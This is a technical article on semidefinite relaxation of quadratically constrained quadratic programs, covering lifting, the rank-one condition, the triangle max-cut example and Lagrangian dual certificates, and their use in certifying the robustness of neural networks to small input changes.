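# Semidefinite relaxation of quadratically constrained quadratic programs, the rank-one condition, and its use in certifying neural networks

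## What is a guaranteed bound, and why are quadratic programs hard to bound?

A quadratically constrained quadratic program (QCQP) is an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are quadratic or linear functions of the variables. Semidefinite relaxation bounds the best value that such a problem can reach by replacing the problem, which is usually too hard to solve exactly, with a larger and easier one. Every problem here is a maximisation, so the optimum of the larger problem is never below that of the original. Park and Boyd (2017), in *General Heuristics for Nonconvex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming*, trace the idea to 1979 and its rapid development to a 1995 result on dividing graphs. They list applications including digital communications, X-ray crystallography and the monitoring of power grids. Researchers have since applied the method to neural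 networks, where the quantity to bound is the damage that a small change in the input can do.

### Attacks and certificates

Take a classifier: a neural network that computes one score for each class and assigns the input to the class with the highest score. Let $\bar x$ be an image whose right class is $\bar y$, and suppose an adversary may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. The allowed inputs form a box $B_\varepsilon(\bar x)$ around the image. For a wrong class $y$, the margin is the score of $y$ minus the score of $\bar y$, and the worst case is the largest margin anywhere in the box:

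$$\ell^\star_y = \max_{x \in B_\varepsilon(\bar x)} \big( f(x)_y - f(x)_{\bar y} \big).$$

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, set up the problem in terms of $\ell^\star_y$. If $\ell^\star_y$ is negative for every wrong class $y$, no allowed change to the input can make the network pick a wrong answer.

An attack searches the box for a harmful input. If the best margin it finds is $-0.3$, the attacker knows only that $\ell^\star_y \ge -0.3$; the true worst case could be $+2$ at some point the search never visited. A margin of $+0.1$ would refute robustness, because one bad input is enough. An attack therefore bounds the worst case from below, and a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Raghunathan and colleagues recount that attackers broke one proposed defence within five days, and that the attacks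 in one paper broke seven defences published at a single 2018 conference. Ordinary testing has the same limit, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out, because each test checks only one of the infinitely many input vectors in the box.

A proof of safety needs an upper bound $L_y \ge \ell^\star_y$. If $L_y$ is negative, then so is $\ell^\star_y$, and $L_y$ certifies that the network is robust against class $y$. The true value $\ell^\star_y$ lies between the best value the attack finds and $L_y$. If the attack fails but $L_y$ is positive, the network may be vulnerable or the bound may just be loose.

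A verifier is called sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, *No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025). A verifier built on upper bounds is sound, at least in theory, but generally not complete.

### Relaxation

Write the problem as maximising $g(x)$ over a set $S$, the feasible set. A relaxation keeps $g$ and replaces $S$ by a larger set $T$ that contains it. The maximum can only go up, for this reason:

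1. Let $x^\star$ be a point of $S$ at which $g$ is largest.
2. Since $T$ contains $S$, the point $x^\star$ also lies in $T$.
3. The maximum over $T$ is therefore at least $g(x^\star)$, which is the maximum over $S$.

The optimum over $T$ is thus an upper bound for any $g$ and $S$. The relaxation gap is the amount by which this bound exceeds the true optimum. If the best point of $T$ lies in $S$, the gap is zero and that point also solves the original problem.

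Enlarging the set helps only if the larger problem is easier to solve, which usually means that it is convex. A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A maximisation problem is convex if its feasible set is convex and its objective is linear or, more generally, concave (curving downwards). In such a problem, every local maximum is global. Moving in a straight line from any feasible point towards a better one stays inside the set and improves the objective immediately, so a point cannot be a local maximum if a better one exists.

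### Quadratic programs and their hardness

In symbols, a QCQP over a vector $x$ of $n$ real variables is

$$\text{maximise } x^\top P_0 x + q_0^\top x + r_0 \quad \text{subject to } x^\top P_i x + q_i^\top x + r_i \le 0, \quad i = 1,\dots,m,$$

where each $P_i$ is a symmetric matrix, each $q_i$ a vector and each $r_i$ a number. (Park and Boyd minimise; flipping the sign of the objective converts one form into the other.) Equations fit as well, since $h(x) = 0$ is the pair $h(x) \le 0$ and $-h(x) \le 0$. Higher powers fit too, at the price of extra variables: to express $x_1^2 x_2$, add $u = x_1^2$ and $v = u x_2$, and write $v$.

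Quadratic programs can be hard because a quadratic constraint can restrict a continuous variable to two values. The equation $x^2 = 1$ factors as $(x-1)(x+1) = 0$, so $x$ must be $+1$ or $-1$. Imposing this constraint on each of $n$ variables leaves exactly $2^n$ feasible points. Combinatorial problems can therefore be written almost directly as quadratic programs. The maximum cut problem, for example, is to split the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Let $x_i = \pm 1$ indicate the group of node $i$. Then $\tfrac12(1 - x_i x_j)$ is 1 if the edge between $i$ and $j$ crosses between the groups and 0 if it does not, and summing over all edges gives a quadratic objective.

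Logical conditions can be encoded in the same way. The constraint $x_i(x_i - 1) = 0$ makes $x_i$ either 0 or 1, and the clause "$x_1$, or not $x_4$, or $x_6$" becomes $x_1 + (1 - x_4) + x_6 \ge 1$. Deciding whether some assignment satisfies a whole list of three-variable clauses is the 3-satisfiability problem, a standard NP-complete problem. A fast method for all QCQPs would therefore also solve 3-satisfiability quickly, and with it every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, which is what it means for QCQPs to be NP-hard. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most researchers expect that none exists.

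A triangle is enough to see a relaxation at work on such a problem. With three nodes and three edges, the best cut crosses 2 edges, since two of the nodes must share a group. Now replace the three constraints $x_i^2 = 1$ by their sum, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2 = 3$. Every old feasible point still qualifies, along with a whole sphere of new ones. On that sphere

$$x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_1x_3 = \tfrac12\big[(x_1+x_2+x_3)^2 - 3\big] \ge -\tfrac32,$$

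so the objective is at most $\tfrac12(3 + \tfrac32) = \tfrac94$, and any point of the sphere whose coordinates sum to zero attains this value. The relaxation gap is $\tfrac14$. The bound is not exact, yet it proves that no cut crosses all three edges, because $\tfrac94$ is less than 3. Certification works on the same terms: a bound on the margin can be some way off and still do its job, provided it is negative. (A sphere is not a convex set. Park and Boyd list QCQPs with one constraint among the few nonconvex cases that have efficient solutions.)

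A local solution is a feasible point, so it gives only a lower bound on the maximum, as an attack does. For example, a local solver maximizing $x^2$ on the interval from $-1$ to $2$ can stop at $x = -1$, a local maximum with value 1, although the true maximum is 4, at $x = 2$. Even local solutions can be hard to find. *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function* (Ahmadi and Zhang, 2020) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one for a quadratic function over a bounded region with flat sides, unless P = NP, which would mean that 3-satisfiability and related problems also have fast algorithms.

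Exact global methods usually use branch and bound, which splits the feasible set into pieces, bounds the objective on each piece (typically by a relaxation) and discards the pieces that cannot contain the optimum. Its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Raghunathan and colleagues reported that earlier exact verifiers could take several hours or more to verify one input to a neural network with about 100 hidden units. Exact methods have improved a great deal since then, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) still describes hard properties as often infeasible to verify within a reasonable computing budget.

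### Positive semidefinite matrices

The line between easy and hard quadratic functions runs through one property of symmetric matrices. A symmetric matrix $M$ is positive semidefinite, written $M \succeq 0$, if $v^\top M v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. An equivalent condition is that $M$ has no negative eigenvalue, where an eigenvalue is the factor by which $M$ stretches a vector whose line it leaves unchanged. Compare

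$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let $v = (a, b)$. Then $v^\top A v = 2a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 = a^2 + b^2 + (a+b)^2$, which is a sum of squares, so $A$ is positive semidefinite. Its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. For $B$, $v^\top B v = a^2 + 4ab + b^2$, which equals $-2$ at $v = (1, -1)$, so $B$ is not positive semidefinite even though all its entries are positive. Its eigenvalues are 3 and $-1$.

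Geometrically, a matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the pairwise inner products of some vectors. Two vectors of length $\sqrt 2$ at an angle of 60 degrees give the entries of $A$. The entries of $B$ would require two unit vectors with inner product 2, which is impossible because the inner product of unit vectors is at most 1.

A QCQP in the maximising form above is convex when $-P_0$ and all of $P_1, \dots, P_m$ are positive semidefinite, and polynomial-time algorithms can then solve it. But even with only linear constraints, a single positive eigenvalue in $P_0$ is enough to make the problem NP-hard. Ahmadi and Zhang cite this known result for minimisation, where the eigenvalue is negative instead.

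### Semidefinite programming

Positive semidefinite matrices themselves form a convex set: if $v^\top M v$ and $v^\top N v$ are both nonnegative, so is the same expression for any weighted average of $M$ and $N$. A semidefinite program maximises a linear function over a slice of this set,

$$\text{maximise } \langle C, X \rangle \quad \text{subject to } \langle A_j, X \rangle = b_j, \;\; j = 1, \dots, m, \quad X \succeq 0,$$

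where the unknown $X$ is a symmetric matrix and $\langle C, X \rangle$ means the sum of the products of matching entries. Linear programming is the special case in which $X$ is diagonal. A semidefinite relaxation turns a QCQP into a program of this kind by giving each product of two variables its own matrix entry and dropping the one requirement, that the matrix have rank one, which would keep the problem hard.

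Semidefinite programs are tractable under certain conditions. De Klerk and Vallentin (2015), in *On the Turing model complexity of interior point methods for semidefinite programming*, restate the standard theorem of Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver. The theorem assumes that the data are rational numbers, that a rational feasible matrix $X_0$ is known, and that, within the space of matrices satisfying the equations, the feasible set contains a ball of radius $r$ around $X_0$ and lies inside a ball of radius $R$. Then for any accuracy $\delta > 0$ one can find a feasible matrix whose value is within $\delta$ of the optimum, in time polynomial in the size of the matrix, the number of constraints, the length of the data, $\log(R/r)$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. The original proof used the ellipsoid method, which is slow in practice. De Klerk and Vallentin proved the same result for an interior-point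 method, the family to which most practical solvers belong. In a maximisation, the value found may be slightly below the relaxation's optimum, so the safe upper bound is that value plus $\delta$.

The conditions on the two balls matter because the solutions of a semidefinite program can be enormous. The matrix with rows $(1, x)$ and $(x, y)$ is positive semidefinite exactly when $y \ge x^2$, so a chain of such blocks can require $x_{k+1} \ge x_k^2$ at every step. If $x_1 = 2$, the hundredth variable has more than $10^{29}$ digits. According to *Hesse's Redemption* (2025), solutions of this size are why the ellipsoid method is not a polynomial-time algorithm for semidefinite programs in general. *A note on the computational complexity of the moment-SOS hierarchy* (2023) states that it is an open question whether any polynomial-time algorithm for them exists.

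### The scope of a certificate

Each problem instance in the annual competition for neural network verifiers consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A certificate is a statement about the network and the two conditions together.

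The condition on inputs normally restricts them to a box or ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around one particular image. A negative bound at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ does not show that the network is robust at $\varepsilon = 0.11$ or around any other image. It also gives no guarantee against a rotation or sticker that changes some pixels by more than $\varepsilon$.

Nobody can prove that a classifier recognises dogs. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, observes that a proof would need a mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog, and that anyone with such a definition would probably not need the network. Robustness can be proved because it is easy to define mathematically, but definitions differ. Raghunathan and colleagues compare the scores against the true class, whereas *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) requires only that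 the output stay the same across the ball. A network that classifies a dog as a cat at every point of the ball fails the first test but passes the second.

The proof also concerns an idealised network. Verifiers usually treat the network as a function of real numbers, but the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding depends on the precision and the order of operations. Szász and colleagues give the example of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which equals 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. They built networks that change their behaviour when they detect such differences, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. Because the networks were deliberately malicious, the result is mainly a warning about models from untrusted sources. But rounding can also matter for ordinary networks when the margin is very close to zero. Ladner and colleagues concede that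 whether a counterexample near the boundary is valid may depend on numerical details of how the network runs, and the 2026 competition fixed one software version and platform to make its results reproducible.

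## How are quadratic constraints lifted into a matrix variable?

The function $3x_1^2 + 4x_1x_2 - x_2^2$ is quadratic in $x_1$ and $x_2$, but it is linear in the products $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$. Lifting makes use of this by giving each product a variable of its own. The products are the entries of a matrix, the outer product of $x$ with itself, and the coefficients fit into a matrix of the same shape:

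$$xx^\top = \begin{pmatrix} x_1^2 & x_1x_2 \\ x_1x_2 & x_2^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The coefficient 4 appears as two 2s because $x_1x_2$ occurs twice in $xx^\top$. Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives back the original function. For any symmetric $C$,

$$x^\top C x = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, x_i x_j = \langle C, xx^\top \rangle.$$

Linear terms do not fit yet, since no entry of $xx^\top$ equals $x_1$. Putting a 1 in front of the vector solves this. Let $v = (1, x_1, \dots, x_n)$. Then

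$$vv^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x^\top \\ x & xx^\top \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_i = \begin{pmatrix} r_i & \tfrac12 q_i^\top \\ \tfrac12 q_i & P_i \end{pmatrix},$$

and the whole quadratic function $f_i(x) = x^\top P_i x + q_i^\top x + r_i$ equals $\langle M_i, vv^\top\rangle$. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2010), in *Semidefinite Relaxation of Quadratic Optimization Problems*, a survey for signal-processing engineers, do the same with an extra variable $t$ that satisfies $t^2 = 1$. If a solution has $t = -1$, flipping the sign of the whole vector makes $t = 1$ and changes no product.

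Now write $P$, without a subscript, for the outer product $vv^\top$, and number its rows and columns from 0. The objective $\langle M_0, P\rangle$ and the constraints $\langle M_i, P\rangle \le 0$ are all linear in $P$. The one remaining condition is that $P$ really is an outer product $vv^\top$ with $v_0 = 1$, and this is equivalent to

$$P \succeq 0, \qquad \operatorname{rank} P = 1, \qquad P_{00} = 1.$$

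If $P = vv^\top$ with $v_0 = 1$, then $P \succeq 0$ because $w^\top vv^\top w = (v^\top w)^2 \ge 0$ for every $w$. It has rank one because every row is a multiple of $v^\top$, and its corner entry is $v_0^2 = 1$. Conversely, suppose $P \succeq 0$ has rank one and corner entry $1$. A symmetric matrix of rank one has the form $\lambda uu^\top$ with $\lambda \neq 0$ and $u$ a unit vector. Since $P \succeq 0$, $\lambda$ is positive, so $P = vv^\top$ with $v = \sqrt{\lambda}\,u$. The corner entry is $v_0^2 = 1$, so $v_0$ is $1$ or $-1$. If it is $-1$, replacing $v$ with $-v$ gives the same matrix and makes $v_0 = 1$.

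So far this only changes the notation, and the new problem is as hard as the old one. But the rank condition is now the only nonconvex constraint (Lindberg and Rodriguez, 2022, *Invariants of SDP Exactness in Quadratic Programming*).

### Dropping the rank condition

A single variable with $x^2 = 1$ shows why the rank condition is not convex. The two feasible matrices, for $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, have the midpoint

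$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank two. Dropping the condition and keeping everything else gives the semidefinite relaxation, also called Shor's relaxation:

$$\text{maximise } \langle M_0, P\rangle \quad \text{subject to } \langle M_i, P\rangle \le 0,\;\; i = 1,\dots,m, \quad P_{00} = 1, \quad P \succeq 0.$$

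This problem is convex because its objective is linear and its feasible set is convex. To verify that the feasible set is convex, let $P$ and $Q$ be feasible matrices and let $R = \theta P + (1-\theta)Q$ with $0 \le \theta \le 1$. Then $\langle M_i, R\rangle = \theta\langle M_i, P\rangle + (1-\theta)\langle M_i, Q\rangle \le 0$, the corner entry of $R$ is $\theta + (1 - \theta) = 1$, and $R \succeq 0$ because the positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set, so $R$ is feasible.

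The optimum is also at least the true one:

1. Let $x$ be any feasible point of the QCQP, and set $v = (1, x)$ and $P = vv^\top$.
2. Then $P \succeq 0$ and $P_{00} = 1$, as shown above.
3. For each constraint, $\langle M_i, P\rangle = f_i(x) \le 0$, so $P$ is feasible in the relaxation.
4. Its objective value there is $\langle M_0, P\rangle = f_0(x)$.

Every value that the QCQP attains is therefore also attained by the relaxation, so the relaxation's optimum is an upper bound on the QCQP's. If the relaxation has no feasible matrix, the QCQP has no feasible point. If an optimal $P$ has rank one, its first column is $(1, x)$ for some feasible $x$ whose value equals the upper bound, so $x$ solves the original problem. Raghunathan and colleagues use the same inclusion to bound the worst-case margin of a network.

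The relaxation is convex, but it has many more variables than the original problem. A symmetric matrix with $n+1$ rows and a fixed corner has $n(n+3)/2$ free entries, so 100 variables become 5,150. For a matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ constraints, the worst-case operation count of one interior-point method is polynomial but grows quickly. Luo and colleagues give it as of order $\max(m,n)^4\, n^{1/2} \log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy.

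The method has more than one origin. Park and Boyd cite a 1987 paper by Shor for the Lagrangian relaxation, which bounds a quadratic program by attaching a multiplier to each constraint. Nesterov, Wolkowicz and Ye, in *Semidefinite Programming Relaxations of Nonconvex Quadratic Optimization*, note that the dual of that relaxation is the semidefinite one, and both are now named after Shor. The matrix form is older. Laurent and Rendl (2003), in *Semidefinite Programming and Integer Programming*, trace semidefinite relaxations of combinatorial problems to Lovász, whose 1979 paper introduced the theta function of a graph, a bound on how many nodes one can pick with no edge between any two of them. Goemans and Williamson made the technique popular in 1995 with their maximum cut algorithm, in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming*.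 In more recent work, the relaxation also appears as the first level of the moment/sums-of-squares hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly large semidefinite programs for polynomial problems.

### The slack in the matrix

Without the rank condition, the lower right block of $P$ no longer has to equal $xx^\top$. Call it $X$, so that

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x^\top \\ x & X \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $P \succeq 0$ exactly when $X - xx^\top \succeq 0$. This is the Schur complement form of the condition, and completing a square proves it. For any number $a$ and vector $w$,

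$$\begin{pmatrix} a \\ w \end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} P \begin{pmatrix} a \\ w \end{pmatrix} = a^2 + 2a\,x^\top w + w^\top X w = (a + x^\top w)^2 + w^\top (X - xx^\top) w.$$

If $X - xx^\top$ is positive semidefinite, the right-hand side is never negative. Conversely, if $P \succeq 0$, choosing $a = -x^\top w$ makes the squared term zero, so $w^\top(X - xx^\top)w \ge 0$.

So $X$ can differ from $xx^\top$ only by a positive semidefinite matrix $S = X - xx^\top$, called the slack. Subtracting multiples of the first row of $P$ from the other rows turns those rows into a column of zeros followed by $S$, so the rank of $P$ is $1$ plus the rank of $S$. The rank-one condition therefore holds exactly when $S = 0$.

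In terms of the slack, each lifted function is

$$\langle M_i, P\rangle = f_i(x) + \langle P_i, S\rangle.$$

If $P_i$ is positive semidefinite, the extra term is nonnegative, because $S$ is a sum of outer products $ss^\top$ and each contributes $s^\top P_i s \ge 0$. Hence $f_i(x) \le \langle M_i, P\rangle \le 0$, so the vector $x$ in the first column satisfies every convex constraint of the original problem, which is a lemma in Park and Boyd. The slack $S$ can offset a violated constraint only if $P_i$ has a negative eigenvalue, and it can raise the objective only if $P_0$ has a positive one. A convex QCQP has neither, so setting $S = 0$ keeps the matrix feasible without lowering the objective. The relaxation is therefore exact, though lifting adds computing time.

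The earlier example of maximising $x^2$ between $-1$ and $2$, where the true maximum is 4, is small enough to draw. Write the interval as the single constraint $(x+1)(x-2) \le 0$, which is $x^2 \le x + 2$. The relaxation is

$$\text{maximise } X \quad \text{subject to } x^2 \le X \le x + 2.$$

In the plane with coordinates $x$ and $X$, the original feasible points form an arc of the parabola $X = x^2$. The relaxation adds the area between the arc and the straight line joining its ends. The highest point of this region, $(2, 4)$, is on the arc, so the bound is exact.

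We can also write the same interval as two linear constraints, $x \ge -1$ and $x \le 2$. Lifting leaves these unchanged, so nothing limits $X$ from above and the relaxation has no finite optimum. The earlier description gives the perfect bound, even though the QCQP has the same feasible set in both cases.

*On the Singularity Degree of Shor Relaxations for 0-1 Programs* (2026) gives the same warning for problems whose variables are 0 or 1, and Dür and Rendl (2021) survey how modelling choices affect the quality of such bounds. Laurent and Rendl compare several encodings of a linear constraint $a^\top x \le \beta$ on 0–1 variables. The simplest replaces each $x_i$ with the diagonal entry $X_{ii}$, which is valid because $x_i^2 = x_i$. When $a$ and $\beta$ are nonnegative, one can instead lift the squared form $(a^\top x)^2 \le \beta^2$, which is stronger. The strongest encoding multiplies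 the constraint by every $x_i$ and every $1 - x_i$ before lifting, which produces $2n$ inequalities in place of one. They cite an experiment in which the squared form seemed to give the best balance between running time and quality. Raghunathan and colleagues also have to choose an encoding for the pixel bounds $l_j \le x_j \le u_j$, and they write them as $(x_j - l_j)(x_j - u_j) \le 0$ before lifting.

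### Vectors and averages

The relaxation replaces numbers with vectors and ordinary products with inner products. The entries of a positive semidefinite matrix are the pairwise inner products of some list of vectors, so a feasible $P$ gives a vector $\vec e$ for the constant 1 and a vector $\vec x_i$ for each variable. The condition $P_{00} = 1$ makes $\vec e$ a unit vector. The entry that stands for $x_i$ is $\vec e \cdot \vec x_i$, the signed length of the projection of $\vec x_i$ onto $\vec e$, and the entry that stands for $x_ix_j$ is $\vec x_i \cdot \vec x_j$.

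The rank of $P$ is the dimension of the space that the vectors span. With rank one they all lie on the line through $\vec e$, each $\vec x_i$ is just the number $x_i$ times $\vec e$, and the inner products are ordinary products again. In general, split each vector into a part along $\vec e$ and a part at right angles to it, $\vec x_i = x_i \vec e + \vec u_i$. Then

$$\vec x_i \cdot \vec x_j = x_i x_j + \vec u_i \cdot \vec u_j,$$

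so the slack matrix $S$ is the table of inner products of the sideways parts. Raghunathan and colleagues use this picture to explain when their bound for a single neuron is loose: the further the input vector leans away from $\vec e$, the larger the output can be.

In the second reading, $P$ is a table of averages. Suppose a feasible point is chosen at random, and let $P$ be the average of its matrix $vv^\top$. Then the vector $x$ in the first column of $P$ holds the means of the variables, $X$ holds the average products (the second moments), and $S = X - xx^\top$ is the covariance matrix. This $P$ is feasible in the relaxation because it is an average of feasible matrices. In the interval example, a fair coin toss between $x = -1$ and $x = 2$ has mean $\tfrac12$ and average square $\tfrac52$, which are the coordinates of the midpoint of the straight line above the parabola.

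The objective value of an average like this is the average of $f_0$ over feasible points, so it cannot exceed the true optimum. A higher value can only come from a matrix that no distribution over feasible points can produce. The relaxation allows such matrices because its constraints only have to hold on average. Park and Boyd describe this as choosing a mean and a covariance to optimise the expected objective, subject to the constraints holding in expectation. Luo and colleagues, whose problems have no linear terms, fix the mean at zero and choose only the covariance. Individual draws may violate every constraint. If one of the constraints is an equation, draws from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance will almost certainly violate it, though they can still be starting points for rounding to a feasible solution.

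### The triangle

The maximum cut of a triangle is the smallest standard example with a gap. Swapping the two groups does not change the cut, so fix $x_1 = 1$ and let node 1 play the part of the constant. Then $v = (1, x_2, x_3)$ and $P$ is a $3 \times 3$ matrix. The constraints $x_2^2 = x_3^2 = 1$ put ones on the diagonal, and the relaxation is

$$\text{maximise } \tfrac12(1 - P_{12}) + \tfrac12(1 - P_{13}) + \tfrac12(1 - P_{23}) \quad \text{subject to } P_{11} = P_{22} = P_{33} = 1,\;\; P \succeq 0,$$

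with the rows now numbered by node. In the vector reading, each node receives a unit vector, and the objective rewards edges whose endpoints point in opposite directions. On a line, two of the three vectors must coincide, so the best cut crosses 2 edges. In a plane the vectors can spread out evenly, at 120 degrees to one another:

$$\vec x_1 = (1, 0), \qquad \vec x_2 = \big(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad \vec x_3 = \big(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

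Every pair has inner product $-\tfrac12$, so

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each edge contributes $\tfrac12(1 + \tfrac12) = \tfrac34$, so the total is $\tfrac94$. *Semidefinite Programming (SDP) Relaxation* (Yuen, 2005) and *Notes for Lecture 7* (Krauthgamer, 2006) give the same value for this graph. No feasible matrix gives a larger total, because the squared length of $\vec x_1 + \vec x_2 + \vec x_3$ is $3 + 2(P_{12} + P_{13} + P_{23})$, which cannot be negative.

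The three rows of $P$ add up to zero, so the rank is at most two. The first two rows are not multiples of each other, so it is exactly two. The slack gives the same answer. The first column assigns $-\tfrac12$ to both $x_2$ and $x_3$, and

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac34 & -\tfrac34 \\ -\tfrac34 & \tfrac34 \end{pmatrix},$$

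which has rank one.

Replacing the three constraints $x_i^2 = 1$ by their sum also gave $\tfrac94$, but only because the triangle is symmetric. Without the edge between nodes 1 and 3, the best cut still crosses 2 edges, but this cruder relaxation gives a bound of about 2.06. The semidefinite bound is exactly 2, because that relaxation keeps every vector at length one, so each of the two remaining edges can contribute at most 1.

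In the triangle, the relaxation gains the extra quarter by allowing averages that no distribution over cuts can produce. Any cut puts at least two nodes in the same group, so $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$ is either $3$ or $-1$, and its average over any distribution of cuts is at least $-1$. Choosing equally among the three best cuts gives an average of $-\tfrac13$ for each product and an objective value of 2. The matrix $P$ has $-\tfrac12$ for each product, and the total of $-\tfrac32$ is below that bound. A distribution over two infeasible points does produce $P$. Both points have $x_1 = 1$, and $(x_2, x_3)$ is roughly $(0.366, -1.366)$ or $(-1.366, 0.366)$ with equal probability. The squares of $x_2$ are about $0.134$ and $1.866$, so they satisfy the relaxed constraint by averaging to 1, although neither equals 1.

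## Why does a dual solution prove the bound?

The relaxation's bound of $\tfrac94$ for the triangle holds because the squared length of a sum of vectors cannot be negative. Lagrangian duality is a systematic way to find such arguments by attaching a number, called a multiplier, to each constraint. If the multipliers satisfy a condition on one matrix, they prove an upper bound that anyone can check without solving an optimization problem.

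Take the problem

$$\text{maximise } x^\top A_0 x \quad \text{subject to } x^\top A_i x \le b_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,m.$$

Linear terms fit this form if $x$ has an extra entry for the constant 1, as in lifting. Choose a multiplier $y_i \ge 0$ for each constraint, and add to the objective $y_i$ times the room left in that constraint. The result is the Lagrangian,

$$L(x, y) = x^\top A_0 x + \sum_i y_i\,(b_i - x^\top A_i x) = b^\top y - x^\top Z x, \qquad Z = \sum_i y_i A_i - A_0.$$

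At a feasible $x$ every added term is nonnegative, so $L(x,y)$ is at least the objective. Now maximise $L$ over all $x$, ignoring the constraints. If $Z \succeq 0$, the maximum is $b^\top y$, at $x = 0$. If $v^\top Z v < 0$ for some $v$, long multiples of $v$ make $L$ as large as one likes, and these multipliers give no bound. The Lagrangian dual is the search for the lowest bound available in this way:

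$$\text{minimise } b^\top y \quad \text{subject to } y \ge 0, \quad \sum_i y_i A_i - A_0 \succeq 0.$$

Two inequalities prove that any such $y$ works. For every feasible $x$,

$$x^\top A_0 x \;\le\; \sum_i y_i\, x^\top A_i x \;\le\; \sum_i y_i b_i = b^\top y.$$

The first inequality holds because $Z \succeq 0$, and the second because $y_i \ge 0$ and $x^\top A_i x \le b_i$. If constraint $i$ is an equation, then $y_i x^\top A_i x = y_i b_i$ whatever the sign of $y_i$, so that multiplier may be negative.

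The proof does not require $y$ to be optimal. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to bound neural networks with a solver that works only on the dual and can stop as soon as the bound is good enough, which for robustness means negative. The multipliers are then a dual certificate. A checker computes $b^\top y$, checks the signs of the multipliers and tests whether $Z \succeq 0$. A matrix $B$ with $Z = B^\top B$ proves that $Z \succeq 0$, since $x^\top Z x$ is then the squared length of $Bx$ and cannot be negative.

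The same two inequalities hold with a feasible matrix $P$ of the relaxation in place of $xx^\top$. The first then needs $\langle Z, P\rangle \ge 0$, which holds, as it did for the slack, because both matrices are positive semidefinite. Hence

$$\text{true maximum} \;\le\; \text{relaxation's optimum} \;\le\; b^\top y.$$

The second of these inequalities is weak duality. It implies that no certificate of this form can beat the relaxation. (With a single constraint, a result called the S-lemma gives conditions under which the best certificate reaches the true maximum.)

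### The certificate for the triangle

The number of edges that cross a cut of the triangle is $\tfrac14 x^\top L x$, where $L$ is the graph's Laplacian, the matrix with each node's number of edges on the diagonal and $-1$ for each edge:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The constraints are $x_i^2 = 1$, so the dual problem is to minimise $y_1 + y_2 + y_3$ subject to $\operatorname{Diag}(y) - \tfrac14 L \succeq 0$, where $\operatorname{Diag}(y)$ is the matrix with $y$ on its diagonal. The three nodes are interchangeable, so we try equal multipliers $y_i = t$. The Laplacian maps $(1,1,1)$ to zero and multiplies every vector whose entries sum to zero by 3, so its eigenvalues are 0, 3 and 3. The eigenvalues of $tI - \tfrac14 L$ are therefore $t$, $t - \tfrac34$ and $t - \tfrac34$. The smallest allowed $t$ is $\tfrac34$, so the bound is $3 \cdot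 \tfrac34 = \tfrac94$.

Written out, this certificate is an identity that holds for all real $x$:

$$\tfrac14 x^\top L x = \tfrac34\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2) - \tfrac14\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)^2.$$

For a cut, the first term on the right is $\tfrac94$ and the second is never positive. The gap of $\tfrac14$ arises because the certificate uses only the fact that a square is nonnegative. The sum of three numbers $\pm1$ is odd, so its square is in fact at least 1.

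A feasible matrix $P$ does not prove an upper bound. Its value and the true maximum are both at most the relaxation's optimum, so its value can be above or below the true maximum. The identity matrix is feasible for the triangle and has value $\tfrac32$, although a cut can cross 2 edges. If a solver returns a feasible $P$ with a wrong-class margin of $-0.01$, the relaxation's optimum and the true worst case might both be $+0.02$. Knowing that $P$ is nearly optimal would help only if someone had bounded its gap from the optimum, which requires an upper bound on the optimum. However, $P$ does limit how much a given certificate can be improved. The matrix for three vectors at 120 degrees has value $\tfrac94$, so no other multipliers can give a better bound than $\tfrac34$ each.

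### Strong duality and strict feasibility

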